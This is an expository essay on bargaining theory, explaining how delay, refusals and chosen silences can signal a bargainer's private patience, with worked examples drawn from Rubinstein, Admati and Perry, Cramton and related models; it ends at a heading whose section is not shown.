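# Delay as a Signal of Patience in Bargaining with Unknown Discount Factors

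## Why waiting can reveal patience

Bargaining theory, a branch of game theory, studies how two parties who could both gain from an agreement settle on its terms. Negotiators usually lose something by waiting. A worker on strike goes without wages, a litigant keeps paying lawyers, and the owner of an empty house keeps paying the mortgage. Whoever loses less can hold out longer and tends to get better terms. Each side would therefore like to know how much the other loses by waiting, but often neither can observe this directly. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied whether waiting itself can reveal it, because an impatient party would lose a lot by rejecting a reasonable offer or taking weeks to answer it.

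The idea that waiting reveals patience is appealing partly because it might explain wasteful delays. In *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000) ask why unions strike and litigants fight on when both sides would do better by settling on the same terms on the first day. They answer that the parties have private information, so they have to learn something about each other before they can agree, and each has a reason to mislead the other.

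### When each side knows the other's patience

A bargainer's discount factor δ is the value now of one unit received one round later. At δ = 0.9, a dollar next round is worth 90 cents now. The discount rate r measures the same impatience per unit of time, with δ = e^(-r × length of round). At a discount rate of 10% a year, δ is about 0.905 if a round lasts a year and about 0.992 if it lasts a month.

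The standard model comes from *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982). Two players divide a pie of size 1. Player 1 proposes a split, and player 2 accepts or refuses. If player 2 refuses, a round passes and player 2 makes the next proposal. They alternate until one of them accepts, with no limit on the number of rounds. The players care only about how much they get and when they get it. Osborne and Rubinstein (2005) acknowledge in *Modeling Bargaining* that this leaves out fairness and insult, which matter a good deal to real people.

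Rubinstein looked for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a pair of strategies that are best replies to each other at every point in the game, including points that play never reaches. This requirement rules out empty threats. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) explains that without it, player 1 could commit to holding out for some share, player 2 could do no better than take the rest, and theory could not predict what the share would be.

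Suppose player 1 always asks for x, and player 2, when proposing, always leaves player 1 with y. Player 2 will accept 1 − x today only if it is at least as good as 1 − y a round later, and player 1 has no reason to be more generous than that, so 1 − x = δ2(1 − y). By the same reasoning y = δ1x. Putting the second equation into the first gives player 1's share:

x = (1 − δ2) / (1 − δ1δ2)

Agreement is immediate, because the opening offer already gives player 2 everything that a refusal could bring.

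No other equilibrium exists. Let M be the most that player 1 could get in any equilibrium when proposing first. When player 2 proposes, player 1 will accept anything above δ1M, so player 2 can get at least 1 − δ1M. Refusing the opening offer is therefore worth at least δ2(1 − δ1M) to player 2 today. So M ≤ 1 − δ2(1 − δ1M), which rearranges to M ≤ x. A symmetric argument shows that player 1 gets at least x.

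With δ1 = 0.9 and δ2 = 0.8, player 1 gets 0.2/0.28, or about 71% of the pie. If player 2's discount factor rises to 0.95, player 1's share drops to 0.05/0.145, or about 34%, even though player 1 is just as patient as before.

Some of player 1's share comes from going first, but this advantage fades as rounds get shorter. When rounds are very short, each player's 1 − δ is close to r times the length of the round. The length cancels, and player 1's share tends to r2/(r1 + r2), which is player 2's discount rate divided by the sum of both players' rates.

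Suppose an uninformed party discounts at 10% a year and faces an informed party that discounts at either 20% (the impatient type) or 5% (the patient type). A "type" is a version of a player that the opponent considers possible. The informed party knows its own type, while the uninformed party knows only how likely each type is. If the uninformed party knew the informed party's type and made the first offer, the informed party would get the following shares.

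| Length of a round | Informed party's share if impatient (20%) | Informed party's share if patient (5%) |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 30.1% | 65.0% |
| One month | 33.1% | 66.5% |
| Vanishingly short | 1/3 | 2/3 |

These numbers depend on the bargaining procedure. Osborne and Rubinstein show that if only one side may make offers, that side takes the whole pie, however impatient it is. Patience helps only a player who can make a counter-offer. The numbers also depend on how players lose from delay. Rubinstein found that when each player loses a fixed sum per round instead of a percentage, the first proposer takes everything if it loses even slightly less per round than the other player.

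The prediction of immediate agreement is more robust, though it has exceptions. In *Time Preferences and Bargaining*, Schweighofer‐Kodritsch (2018) proved that the equilibrium stays unique and efficient for people with present bias, who put extra weight on getting things now. But certain preferences that violate present bias allow equilibria with delay and gradually rising offers, even when nobody has private information. A long negotiation therefore doesn't by itself prove that someone was concealing their patience.

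### Why talk fails and waiting can work

The informed party gains a third of the pie by passing for patient, and the uninformed party knows this. Neither type loses anything by saying "I can wait," so an impatient type would say it whenever a patient type would, and the uninformed party learns nothing from it. Cramton makes this point in *Strategic Delay in Bargaining with Two-Sided Uncertainty* (1992) with the example of a house seller, who cannot convince a buyer that she values the house highly just by saying so. She has to do something that a seller who valued it less would find unattractive. Economists call such an act a costly signal. A familiar example is a long warranty on a used car, which only the owner of a good car can afford to offer.

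Waiting can reveal patience because delay reduces the value of a share more for an impatient party than for a patient one. A share x that arrives after t years is worth x·e^(-rt) today to a party with annual discount rate r. Suppose the informed party can have half the pie now or two thirds of it in two years. An impatient type with r = 0.2 values the later share at 0.667 × e^(-0.4), about 0.45, and takes half now. A patient type with r = 0.05 values it at 0.667 × e^(-0.1), about 0.60, and waits. An onlooker who knew the two options could infer the type from the choice.

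The example relies on a condition called single-crossing. On a graph of the informed party's share against time, each type has curves connecting the combinations it finds equally good. Along each curve, the share grows at that type's discount rate. The rate is 20% for the impatient type and 5% for the patient type, so at any point the impatient type's curve is four times as steep. This means that, from any given time and share, the impatient type needs more compensation than the patient type for each extra month of waiting. Because of this difference in steepness, a curve of one type can cross a curve of the other only once.

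It follows that in equilibrium the patient type never settles earlier than the impatient type. Say the impatient type ends up with share a at time s, and the patient type with share b at time t. Neither may prefer the other's outcome, or it would copy the other's behavior:

a·e^(-0.2s) ≥ b·e^(-0.2t) and b·e^(-0.05t) ≥ a·e^(-0.05s)

Multiply the two inequalities together and the shares cancel, leaving 0.15t ≥ 0.15s. The patient type settles later, or at the same time.

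In their survey *Signalling*, Kreps and Sobel (1994) call an equilibrium separating if each type sends a different signal and pooling if all types send the same one. Single-crossing is compatible with both. It rules out an impatient type waiting longer than a patient one, but it does not guarantee that anyone waits.

### Refusing, replying late, and offers that sort

In a single sentence, Kreps and Sobel describe a buyer showing that he does not want the good very much by rejecting a high offer or by delaying a counter-offer. These two signals are easy to confuse, but the buyer gives up something different with each.

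Refusing an offer delays agreement by at least one round, and the rules of the game set the length of a round. If a round lasts a year, the impatient type loses about 18% of the value of whatever it gets next. If a round lasts a day, the loss is about 0.05%, which almost anyone could accept to imitate a patient refusal. This is a problem for Rubinstein's 1985 model, in which the informed party can show patience only by refusing and countering.

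The informed party chooses how long to wait before replying, and so chooses how much it loses by waiting. Shortening the minimum time between offers does not reduce the loss from a chosen silence of six months. Anat Admati and Motty Perry modeled this kind of delay in 1987. In Cramton's extension of their model, both sides have private information and both begin by staying silent. Each becomes more pessimistic about the possible gains as the silence continues, until the more impatient one makes an offer. If there is anything to gain from a deal, they reach it after at most two offers.

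Cramton opens the paper with a 1969 news report from Panmunjom, Korea, where an American and a North Korean general sat across from each other in silence for four and a half hours, each waiting for the other to speak, until the North Korean walked out. The generals could presumably have spoken at any time, but in Cramton's model a bargainer who has made an offer may not improve it until the other side answers. This restriction matters because if the uninformed party could keep improving its offer during the silence, the informed party would have less control over how long the wait lasts.

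Sometimes the uninformed party separates the types by making an offer that only one of them will accept. Suppose both sides expect that a refusal today will lead, a year from now, to a deal that gives the informed party two thirds. That later deal is worth about 0.55 today to the impatient type and 0.63 to the patient type, so the impatient type accepts an offer of 0.6 today and the patient type refuses it. Kreps and Sobel call this screening when the uninformed party sets the terms, and signalling when the informed party takes the lead. With alternating offers, both happen at once, and the same refusal can be a response to the uninformed party's screening offer and the first part of the informed party's signal.

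Screening can also proceed in small steps. In the model of Cramton (1984), in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, the seller makes all the offers, and each price sets a cutoff. Remaining buyers who value the object above the cutoff buy, and the rest hold out for a lower price, so the seller learns a little more about them from each refusal. The seller's valuation is also private, and the seller signals a high one by asking high prices. Once a price is so high that no buyer would pay it, asking for more gives up no further chance of a sale, so the sellers with the highest valuations cannot distinguish themselves from one another in that round.

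### What the uninformed party has to believe

When a player's patience is private information, a prediction has to specify beliefs as well as actions. The prediction is usually a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each strategy is a best reply at every point given current beliefs, and players update those beliefs by Bayes' rule wherever it applies. Suppose the uninformed player initially considers the patient and impatient types equally likely, and the patient type always refuses a particular offer. A refusal then raises the probability of the patient type from 50% to 100% if the impatient type always accepts, but only to about 67% if the impatient type bluffs by refusing half the time.

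Bayes' rule does not determine what players should believe after an action that nobody was expected to take. Sequential equilibrium, a stricter concept used in most of the early bargaining papers, also requires beliefs after such surprises to be close to what Bayes' rule would give if players made small random mistakes. This still allows a wide range of beliefs. For example, both types can settle at once for half the pie because the uninformed party would take any silence as a sign of impatience and respond harshly. Nobody is then ever silent, so the belief is never tested. Kreps and Sobel describe this as threatening with beliefs. Binmore and colleagues call the set of sequential equilibria in such games "typically enormously large".

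Theorists have proposed tests to rule out implausible beliefs. Under the best-known test, the intuitive criterion, the uninformed party should not attribute a surprising act to a type that could not possibly gain from it. In the case of the settlement at one half, an impatient type that stayed silent for two years and then demanded two thirds would get 0.45 even if the demand succeeded, which is less than the half it could have had. The patient type would get 0.60. The uninformed party should therefore conclude that it faces the patient type, so the harsh response is no longer justified.

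The argument is appealing, but Kreps and Sobel report that critics object to its use of the suspect equilibrium's payoffs to judge who could gain. Binmore and colleagues thought it premature to adopt any of the proposed tests for general use. Another approach is to set the tests aside and study what the possible outcomes have in common. Watson's (1998) *Alternating-Offer Bargaining with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* does this for the case where both sides' discount rates are private, deriving the full set of payoffs and bounds on the agreements. Predictions depend heavily on how people actually interpret an unexpected silence, which the mathematics leaves open.

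### Private patience and private valuations

In most of the literature, traders' private information is how much they value the deal, rather than how patient they are. In Cramton's 1992 model, all traders share a known discount rate r. A buyer who values the object at B and pays p at time t gets e^(-rt)(B − p), so delay costs the buyer r(B − p) per unit of time, the discount rate times the gain from the deal. Suppose two buyers both discount at 10% and face a price of $100,000. One values the house at $110,000 and loses about $950 by waiting a year. The other values it at $150,000 and loses about $4,800. The first buyer will behave like a patient person only because little is at stake.

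This is why results about private valuations can carry over, with care, to private patience. It is also why a delay can be hard to interpret. A buyer with a 5% rate and a $40,000 gain and a buyer with a 20% rate and a $10,000 gain both initially lose about $2,000 a year from waiting. A seller who sees only how long a buyer holds out may not be able to tell whether that buyer is patient or just has less to gain from the deal.

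Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that if buyer and seller have private valuations and cannot be sure that any gain from trade exists, no voluntary, unsubsidized procedure can always secure the gains in full, so some delay or breakdown is unavoidable. Ausubel and colleagues note that the theorem does not apply when the valuations are known and only the discount factors are private, since the parties could trade at once at any price between the two valuations. For this reason, they leave private discount factors out of their account of bargaining over time. In the running example, both types would accept an even split on the first day if the rules offered nothing else. Any delay there comes from the contest over who gets the larger share, and its length depends on the moves the rules allow.

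## When refusing an offer is the only way to show patience

Rubinstein's *A Bargaining Model with Incomplete Information About Time Preferences* (1985) introduced private information about patience into the alternating-offers game. Both parties know the uninformed party's discount factor, and the uninformed party initially believes that the informed party is impatient with probability p. Because the length of a round is fixed, the informed party can give evidence of patience only by refusing an offer and making a counter-offer a round later.

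Li (2008), in *Information collection in bargaining*, restates the model with discount factors, so the running example can be worked through in numbers. Li makes explicit the assumption that the impatient type would rather wait a round for the patient type's terms than settle now on its own terms, which gives it a reason to bluff. The example easily satisfies this assumption. With one-year rounds, the patient type's 65.0% a year from now is worth 53.2% today to the impatient type. If the uninformed party knew it was facing the impatient type, that type could get only 36.7% today, even when making the offer itself.

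### A safe offer or a gamble

Write δU for the uninformed party's discount factor, δI for the impatient type's and δP for the patient type's. With one-year rounds these are 0.905, 0.819 and 0.951. Against a known patient type, the uninformed party would keep

V = (1 − δP) / (1 − δUδP)

which is 35.0%, and offer the other 65.0%. Both types would accept that offer, so the uninformed party can always have 35.0% at once.

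The uninformed party can also gamble on a screening offer, which only the impatient type accepts. The impatient type will accept only if the offer gives it at least as much as it could get by bluffing, which means refusing now to pass as the patient type. If the bluff works, the uninformed party will accept δU·V, or 31.7%, next year, because refusing would bring it 35.0% only a year after that. The bluffer would then keep 68.3%, which is worth 55.9% to it today. The screening offer must therefore give the impatient type at least 55.9%, leaving at most 44.1% for the uninformed party.

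The gamble thus pays 44.1% against the impatient type. Against the patient type it pays 31.7% a year late, which is worth 28.7% today. It beats the safe 35.0% when p is above about 41%. In symbols, the threshold is

p* = V(1 − δU²) / [1 − δI − δU(δU − δI)V]

Below the threshold, the uninformed party offers the patient type's terms and both types accept immediately, so the patient type doesn't have to prove its patience and the impatient type gets the same terms without bluffing. The threshold depends on how much the impatient type would lose by waiting. If the impatient type discounted at 40% a year instead of 20%, it would give up more to avoid a year's delay, and screening would be worthwhile once p reached about 25%.

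### Offers above the threshold

When p is above the threshold, the patient type can no longer refuse an offer and then claim 68.3%. Suppose p is 50%, and the informed party refuses a screening offer and offers the uninformed party 31.7%. An impatient type would do the same if it expected the offer to be accepted. Under Rubinstein's assumptions about beliefs, this counter-offer is not evidence of patience. The uninformed party still puts p at 50% and refuses 31.7% because making another screening offer is worth more to it, so the patient type has to offer more than 31.7%.

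Let x be the share the uninformed party keeps under its screening offer, and y the share it receives from the patient type's counter-offer. Two indifference conditions determine them:

1 − x = δI(1 − y)

y = p·δU·x + (1 − p)·δU²·y

The first condition makes the impatient type indifferent between accepting the screening offer and copying the patient type's refusal and counter-offer. The second applies to an uninformed party that has learned nothing from the refusal. Accepting y must be as good for it as refusing and screening again, which would bring x one round later from the impatient type or y two rounds later from the patient type. Solving the two equations gives

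y = p·δU(1 − δI) / [1 − (1 − p)δU² − p·δUδI]

At p = 50%, x is 48.6% and y is 37.2%. The uninformed party opens by offering 51.4%, which the impatient type accepts. The patient type refuses and, a year later, offers 37.2% and keeps 62.8%. The uninformed party accepts because it is now certain that it faces the patient type. The uninformed party would gain nothing by opening with a tougher demand, because both types would refuse and offer 37.2% a year later, which is less than it could have had today.

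The impatient type gains from the uninformed party's uncertainty, getting 51.4% instead of the 30.1% it would get if its type were known. The patient type loses, because it gets 62.8% after a year's delay, worth 59.7% today, when it would get 65.0% immediately if it could prove its discount rate. The uninformed party gets about 41% on average, compared with about 52% if it knew the other side's type.

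### Why there are many other equilibria

Other offers can also occur in a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, because beliefs after an unexpected move are unrestricted. This is easiest to see when each round costs a fixed sum, a case Osborne and Rubinstein (1990) treat in detail in *Bargaining and markets*. Suppose the parties are dividing $100, and each round costs the uninformed party $2, the impatient type $4 and the patient type $1. If the uninformed party knew the other party's type and proposed first, it would take the whole $100 from the impatient type but get only $1 from the patient type.

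Now suppose the type is private and p is at most two thirds. Any split that gives the uninformed party between $2 and $99 can then be an equilibrium in which both types accept at once. At the $99 extreme, the informed party accepts $1 because any counter-offer would convince the uninformed party that it was impatient, and the uninformed party would then insist on at least $98. The patient type could get $2 by refusing, but the extra round would cost it $1, so it would gain nothing. This equilibrium rests on what theorists call an optimistic conjecture, in which the uninformed party takes every unexpected move as a sign of weakness.

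Optimistic conjectures can also sustain a long standoff. If each round lasts a month, both sides can demand the entire $100 for twelve months and then settle at $50 each. They hold out because if either side gave way early, they would immediately settle on the terms worst for that side. The impatient type spends $48 to get its $50, but it would do even worse by conceding early.

Making offers more often doesn't eliminate this standoff. With daily rounds, each refusal delays agreement by only a day, but the threat can sustain proportionally more refusals, so about a year of delay remains possible. Since the patient and impatient types wait equally long, the uninformed party learns nothing from the delay about which type it is facing.

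### Which beliefs are reasonable

To get a definite prediction, Rubinstein restricted how the uninformed party may interpret a refusal. Under the most persuasive restriction, the uninformed party must conclude that it faces the patient type if the counter-offer would leave the patient type better off than the offer just refused, and the impatient type worse off.

This rules out the $99 equilibrium. Suppose the informed party refuses its $1 and asks for $3 a round later. The patient type would net $2, while the impatient type would lose $1. The uninformed party must therefore believe it faces the patient type, so it accepts.

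The reasoning is close to that of the intuitive criterion, but its benchmark is an offer that has actually been made. This makes it less open to the objection that theorists judge a surprising move by the payoffs of the equilibrium that the move calls into question. It does assume that the informed party expected its counter-offer to succeed and that the uninformed party knows exactly how much each type loses from delay. If the impatient type might lose only $1.50 a round, it too would gain from asking for $3, and the request would be much weaker evidence of patience.

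Another restriction applies to counter-offers that both types would prefer to the refused offer. Rubinstein required that such a counter-offer not make the uninformed party more confident that its opponent is impatient. Li's stricter version leaves the belief unchanged. This seems reasonable, because the uninformed party can learn little about its opponent's type from a demand that either type would like to make.

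But the rule above the threshold is somewhat odd. Only the patient type is supposed to refuse there, so a refusal alone should prove patience, yet a greedy counter-offer restores the uninformed party's original doubt. One defense is to treat the refusal and the counter-offer as parts of a single plan, since an impatient type that departed from its expected behavior would presumably refuse in order to make a greedy demand. This defense is reasonable but not compelling, and much of the solution depends on it.

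The remaining restrictions are more technical. Once the uninformed party is certain of its opponent's type, it stays certain, even if a supposedly patient opponent starts pushing for a quick deal. It accepts any offer it finds exactly as good as refusing. Neither type of informed party may offer it less than it would accept from a known patient type, so the informed party cannot reveal its type through offers that are sure to fail. Li also considers only pure strategies, which excludes an impatient type that bluffs some of the time.

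Bikhchandani (1992) returned to Rubinstein's model, imposed monotonicity conditions on beliefs to rule out the equilibria that rest on optimistic conjectures, and characterized the equilibria that survive. Ruling out beliefs that treat every surprise as weakness has broad appeal, but it is harder to say what the uninformed party should believe instead. The answer affects both how the pie is divided and how credible a refusal is.

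### What happens when offers become rapid

In Rubinstein's solution, bargaining ends by the second round, so the delay is at most one round. If the parties can exchange offers every day, the patient type proves its patience by waiting a day. The next table keeps p at 50% and changes only the length of the round.

| Length of a round | Threshold p* | Impatient type's share, agreed at once | Patient type's share, agreed one round later |
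|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 41.2% | 51.4% | 62.8% |
| One month | 40.1% | 59.2% | 60.2% |
| Vanishingly short | 40% | 60% | 60% |

The two types' shares converge because the impatient type loses little by waiting a short time. With monthly rounds, a difference of one percentage point between the shares is enough to tempt it to pose as patient. The patient type can still show that it is patient, but it gains almost nothing by doing so.

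Below the threshold, rapid offers lead to the Coasean outcome, in which the parties agree almost immediately on the terms the uninformed party would get from an opponent known to be patient. The outcome is named after Ronald Coase, who argued in 1972 that a monopolist selling a durable good would lose its power to charge high prices if it could cut them quickly. Above the threshold, delay also vanishes, but the terms are not fully Coasean. At p = 50%, the uninformed party keeps about 40% of the pie, compared with the third it would get from an opponent known to be patient.

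To illustrate Coase's reasoning, suppose a seller makes all the offers for a house that a buyer values at either $150,000 or $110,000. The buyer expects the price to fall to $110,000 if she refuses today's offer. At a 10% discount rate, a buyer with the higher valuation loses about $3,800 by waiting a year for the lower price, but only about $11 by waiting a day. If the seller can change the price daily, that buyer won't pay more than about $110,011 today. Faruk Gul, Hugo Sonnenschein and Robert Wilson proved more generally in 1986 that when everyone knows there is some gain from trade, delay disappears as the seller's offers become more frequent.

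Gul and Sonnenschein (1988), in *On Delay in Bargaining with One-Sided Uncertainty*, extended the result to alternating offers. They showed that, under the standard assumptions, delay requires a significant time between offers. Once offers are frequent enough, the chance that bargaining lasts longer than any given short period, such as a day, becomes negligible. This undermines the explanation economists had hoped to give for delay, that buyers with lower valuations wait longer to distinguish themselves. The model concerns private valuations, but the difficulty applies equally to private patience, where refusals that cause little delay are just as easy to imitate.

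The result requires some assumptions about behavior. A seller who is more optimistic about the buyer's valuation must ask for more. The buyer's offers may affect the seller's beliefs only when the seller would accept at least one offer the buyer might make. Most importantly, behavior must be stationary, meaning that the parties act the same way as long as the uninformed party's belief stays the same.

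The twelve-month standoff over $100 violates stationarity. The parties refuse to compromise for a year and then compromise, although neither has learned anything about the other. This behavior may seem contrived, but stationarity is also a demanding assumption. Under it, the history of a negotiation can affect how the parties bargain only through what it reveals about the informed party's type. For example, a union could not become tougher merely because management had broken an established pattern of concessions.

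As Li recounts, Lawrence Ausubel and Raymond Deneckere showed in 1989 that a seller who makes all the offers can earn anything from almost nothing to the full monopoly profit, if strategies may depend freely on history and the buyer's possible valuations extend down to the seller's own. If the buyer expects the price to fall slowly, but to collapse if the seller ever cuts it faster, the seller has a reason to keep to the slow schedule. Their condition on valuations has no direct counterpart when only patience is private, but the $100 example shows that history-dependent behavior can produce long delays in that case too.

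I would not treat the no-delay result as a forecast of how long real negotiations last.

When the parties can exchange offers every day, refusals that distinguish patient from impatient bargainers cannot by themselves explain a long standoff.

### Whether a small doubt can have a large effect

If the outcome were Coasean for every p below 100%, the uninformed party's share would jump when p reached 100%. With very short rounds, the uninformed party would keep two thirds of the pie if it were sure that its opponent was impatient. With a 1% chance that the opponent was patient, it would keep only one third, the same share as if it were sure that the opponent was patient.

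*One-Sided Uncertainty and Delay in Reputational Bargaining* (Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, 2011) attributes this jump to Rubinstein's 1985 model and calls it troubling. It adds that the same jump occurs in durable-goods monopoly, where only the lowest possible valuation matters to the seller. In the house example, the seller could charge $150,000 if certain of the higher valuation, but little more than $110,000 if 99% certain.

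Rubinstein's theorem, as Li states it, has no such jump. Li points out that the uninformed party's payoff is continuous in its belief, and the formula for y confirms this. Write rU and rI for the annual discount rates of the uninformed party and the impatient type. As rounds become very short, the uninformed party's share above the threshold approaches

p·rI / [(2 − p)rU + p·rI]

In the running example, this share is 66.2% at p = 99%, compared with 66.7% at certainty. It falls gradually to one third as p falls to 40%, and stays there for lower values of p. The description by Abreu and colleagues therefore fits Rubinstein's solution only below the threshold.

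The difference depends on how the uninformed party interprets a refusal. If it took the refusal of a screening offer as conclusive proof of patience, whatever counter-offer followed, the patient type could claim its full terms, and the impatient type would be tempted to refuse too. To be sure that the impatient type would accept, the uninformed party could keep at most 44.1% with one-year rounds, or 34.3% with monthly rounds, even if p were 99%. As rounds shortened further, the uninformed party's maximum share would fall toward one third, and the jump would return. Rubinstein's solution avoids the jump because a greedy counter-offer does not convince the uninformed party that its opponent is patient.

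Fixed costs produce a jump even under Rubinstein's restrictions, but at a different belief. In the $100 example, refusing a counter-offer and screening again changes the uninformed party's expected payoff by 6p − 4 dollars, however large the counter-offer already is. When p is above two thirds, this change is positive, so the uninformed party keeps asking for more until it demands the entire $100. The impatient type accepts, and the patient type refuses and offers $96 a round later. Just below two thirds, the uninformed party gets only $4 from the impatient type and nothing from the patient type. Its expected payoff, after the cost of waiting, drops from about $98 to about $2. With discounting, waiting costs more as the share at stake grows, so the uninformed party stops asking for more before it demands the full $100.

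## When a bargainer can choose how long to wait

A refusal shows little about a bargainer's patience if the next offer can follow a day later. In *Strategic Delay in Bargaining*, Admati and Perry (1987) changed the rules of the alternating-offers game so that waiting could show more. In their version, a party that rejects an offer chooses how long to wait before making a counter-offer, subject only to a minimum delay. The other side cannot change its last offer until then.

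In their model, the buyer's valuation is private. Suppose everyone knows that a house is worth $100,000 to its seller. The buyer values it at either $150,000 or $110,000, and both sides discount at 10% a year. If the seller knew the buyer's valuation and replies were almost instant, the two would split the gain equally, at a price of $125,000 or $105,000.

In the equilibrium that Ausubel and colleagues describe, the seller opens by asking $125,000. A buyer with the higher valuation pays it. A buyer with the lower valuation refuses, stays silent for a long time, and then offers $105,000, which the seller accepts immediately.

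The silence has to be long enough to deter a buyer with the higher valuation from imitating it. That buyer would gain $25,000 by paying the asking price now, or $45,000 by waiting and paying $105,000. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a gain of $45,000 in about 5.9 years is worth $25,000 today, so the silence has to last at least that long. After any shorter silence, the seller would have to suspect that the buyer has the higher valuation.

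The minimum gap between offers doesn't enter this calculation, so the delay survives even when replies could be instant.

Admati and Perry found that for some parameter values, delay of this kind occurs in the only sequential equilibrium that satisfies an intuitive restriction on beliefs. Ausubel and colleagues add that this result holds only if the seller thinks the higher valuation is sufficiently likely. At intermediate probabilities, there are several equilibria. When the higher valuation is unlikely, the seller asks for $105,000 at the start and nobody waits.

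How often offers can be made matters much more when only the seller makes offers and can change the price as often as the rules allow. Ausubel and colleagues give an example with a 10% discount rate and buyers whose valuations range from the seller's own up to some maximum. The opening price is 4.2% of the maximum with weekly offers and 1.63% with daily offers. In Cramton's 1992 version of the game with chosen delays, going from daily offers to offers every minute changes the parties' payoffs by less than 0.1%.

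A buyer could also try to look unenthusiastic by making a very low counter-offer. Cramton, following Admati and Perry, considers price a weaker signal than delay because weak bargainers can imitate a low offer more easily. If the seller accepts the offer, the buyer gets a bargain. If the seller refuses, the buyer loses only the time until the next offer, which may be very short.

Price is even less useful for proving patience. Patient and impatient types lose the same amount by giving up a tenth of the pie today, so a concession in an immediate deal cannot distinguish them.

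### The shortest wait that proves patience

Neither Admati and Perry nor Cramton studied private discount rates, but their reasoning can illustrate what would happen in the running example. With near-instant replies, the informed party would get one third of the pie if known to be impatient (a discount rate of 20% a year) and two thirds if known to be patient (5%).

Suppose the uninformed party opens by offering one third. The patient type refuses, stays silent for T years, and then claims two thirds. The shortest T that proves anything leaves the impatient type indifferent between taking one third now and copying the patient type:

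1/3 = (2/3)·e^(-0.2T)

This gives T = ln(2)/0.2, or about 3.5 years. The patient type is willing to wait that long because the later share is worth 56% of the pie to it today.

Write rU, rI and rP for the annual rates of the uninformed party, the impatient type and the patient type. The general formula is

T = ln[(rU + rI)/(rU + rP)] / rI

The denominator uses the impatient type's discount rate because the wait must be long enough to deter that type from copying the patient type. The patient type's own rate affects the wait only through the share it can claim. If the patient type discounted at 1% instead of 5%, its share would rise to 91% of the pie. The impatient type would then have more to gain by copying it, so the patient type would have to stay silent for longer, about 5.0 years.

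Making the impatient type more impatient has two opposing effects on the wait. If the shares stayed at one third and two thirds, doubling its discount rate to 40% would halve the wait to 1.7 years. But an informed party known to discount at 40% would get only a fifth of the pie, which makes bluffing more tempting. With both effects, the wait falls only to 3.0 years.

Treating interest as the only cost of delay produces waits of several years, which seem absurd for most negotiations. Disputes often reduce value much faster than interest alone would. If all three discount rates were thirty times as high, the wait would be about 42 days, and the parties would lose the same proportions of the pie. Ausubel and colleagues put the average length of a strike in the United States at about 40 days.

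In *Final Offer*, a documentary about the 1984 negotiations between General Motors Canada and the auto workers' union, one union leader remarks early in the strike that holding out for a month might show that the company had nothing more to give, but that five days would not. The leader was judging the company's ability to pay rather than its patience, but the reasoning is the same as in the model.

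The two-type example probably understates the wait. Suppose the informed party's rate could be anything from 5% to 20%. The most patient type now has to distinguish itself from a 6% type, which minds waiting only slightly more. If only the 20% type accepted the opening offer, and every other type waited just long enough to deter imitation, a type with rate r would wait

T(r) = (1/rU)·ln[ rI(rU + r) / (r(rU + rI)) ]

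For the 5% type this is about 6.9 years, twice as long as before. Its two-thirds share would be worth only 47% today. How long a patient bargainer has to wait therefore depends on which other types the uninformed party considers possible, even if none of those types is present.

### Who pays for the signal

In the two-type example, the patient type waits 3.5 years to get two thirds of the pie. The delay reduces the present value of that share to 56% of the pie, so the patient type gives up about 11 percentage points to prove its patience. The uninformed party has nothing to prove but also has to wait, and its third of the pie is worth only 24% today, a loss of about 10 points. It loses a larger fraction of its share than the patient type does, 29% against 16%, because it discounts at twice the rate.

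The uninformed party could shorten the delay by offering the impatient type more at the start. If it offered half the pie, a wait of 1.4 years would be enough to deter a bluff. But if the two types are equally likely, this would reduce its expected payoff from 45% of the pie to 39%. The higher offer shortens the wait if the informed party is patient, but gives up another sixth of the pie if the informed party is impatient.

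The patient type may be worse off when it has a reliable way to prove its patience, because the uninformed party can then treat anyone who settles early as impatient and offer less. In Rubinstein's solution with very rapid offers and p at 50%, each type of informed party gets about 60% of the pie almost immediately. When the informed party can choose a long silence, the patient type gets the equivalent of 56% and the impatient type 33%. The uninformed party's expected payoff rises from 40% to 45%.

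The uninformed party also has a reason to risk a standoff at lower values of p. It does better by offering one third than by immediately conceding two thirds whenever p is above about 23%, compared with 40% in Rubinstein's solution with rapid offers.

### When both sides wait for the other to speak

In Cramton's 1992 model, where both valuations are private, the bargainers may delay before the first offer as well as after it. Either side may make the first offer, and the one that expects the larger gain does so.

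Suppose a seller and a buyer could each value an item at anything from $0 to $100, with every value equally likely. The item is actually worth $10 to the seller and $40 to the buyer, both discount at 10% a year, and they can reply to each other almost instantly. In Cramton's equilibrium, both start by making no offer. A seller who valued the item at $0 would make an offer immediately, but this seller waits about 3.0 years and then asks for $40.

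The seller reveals a valuation of $10 by speaking at that moment. The price of $40 is halfway between this valuation and $70, the lowest valuation at which a buyer would accept. The actual buyer refuses and stays silent for another 6.9 years before offering $25, which splits the true gain equally. The seller accepts immediately.

The buyer's silence, beyond the minimum gap between offers, lasts

(δ/r)·ln[(b̃ − s)/(B − s)]

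Here s is the seller's valuation, which the first offer has revealed, and B is the buyer's actual valuation. The lowest valuation at which a buyer would have accepted that offer is b̃. Both sides discount at the rate r, and δ is the discount factor over the minimum gap, so it is close to 1 when replies can be fast. In the example, the logarithm is ln(60/30) = ln(2).

The proportion of the gain that survives this silence is close to (B − s)/(b̃ − s), which does not depend on the discount rate. With s = 0, b̃ = 1 and B = 0.5, the silence destroys half the surplus whether the traders discount at 5% or at 500% a year. A higher rate makes the silence shorter, but each month of it destroys proportionally more of the surplus. Cheaper or faster negotiation would not reduce this loss, because a silence that destroys less surplus is also a weaker signal.

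The loss is also large when averaged over all the valuations in the example. Cramton's traders gain about $9.38 on average, out of a possible $16.67, so waiting uses up about 44% of the potential gains.

Cramton compares this game with a procedure in which buyer and seller each name a price once, trade halfway between the two prices if the buyer's is higher, and otherwise walk away for good. That procedure yields average gains of 9/64, about 84% of the potential gains, but it requires the parties to abandon some deals that both know would be profitable. The game with silences yields less on average, but 43% of traders do better under it. These traders have little to gain from a deal, such as sellers with valuations above $57, and seldom or never trade in the one-shot procedure.

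Outcomes can be even worse when offers are rapid, traders can't choose to stay silent, and both sides have private valuations. Ausubel and colleagues discuss two models, from 1984 and 1990, in which only the seller makes offers and both sides' valuations have the same range. As offers become more frequent, a seller known to have the lowest valuation earns almost nothing. That seller has a strong reason to pose as one with a higher valuation, so almost all the other sellers have to delay so long that trade virtually stops. Cramton's equilibrium avoids this near-halt in trade because a trader who reveals a low valuation still gets a reasonable share.

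### Why the other side has to keep quiet

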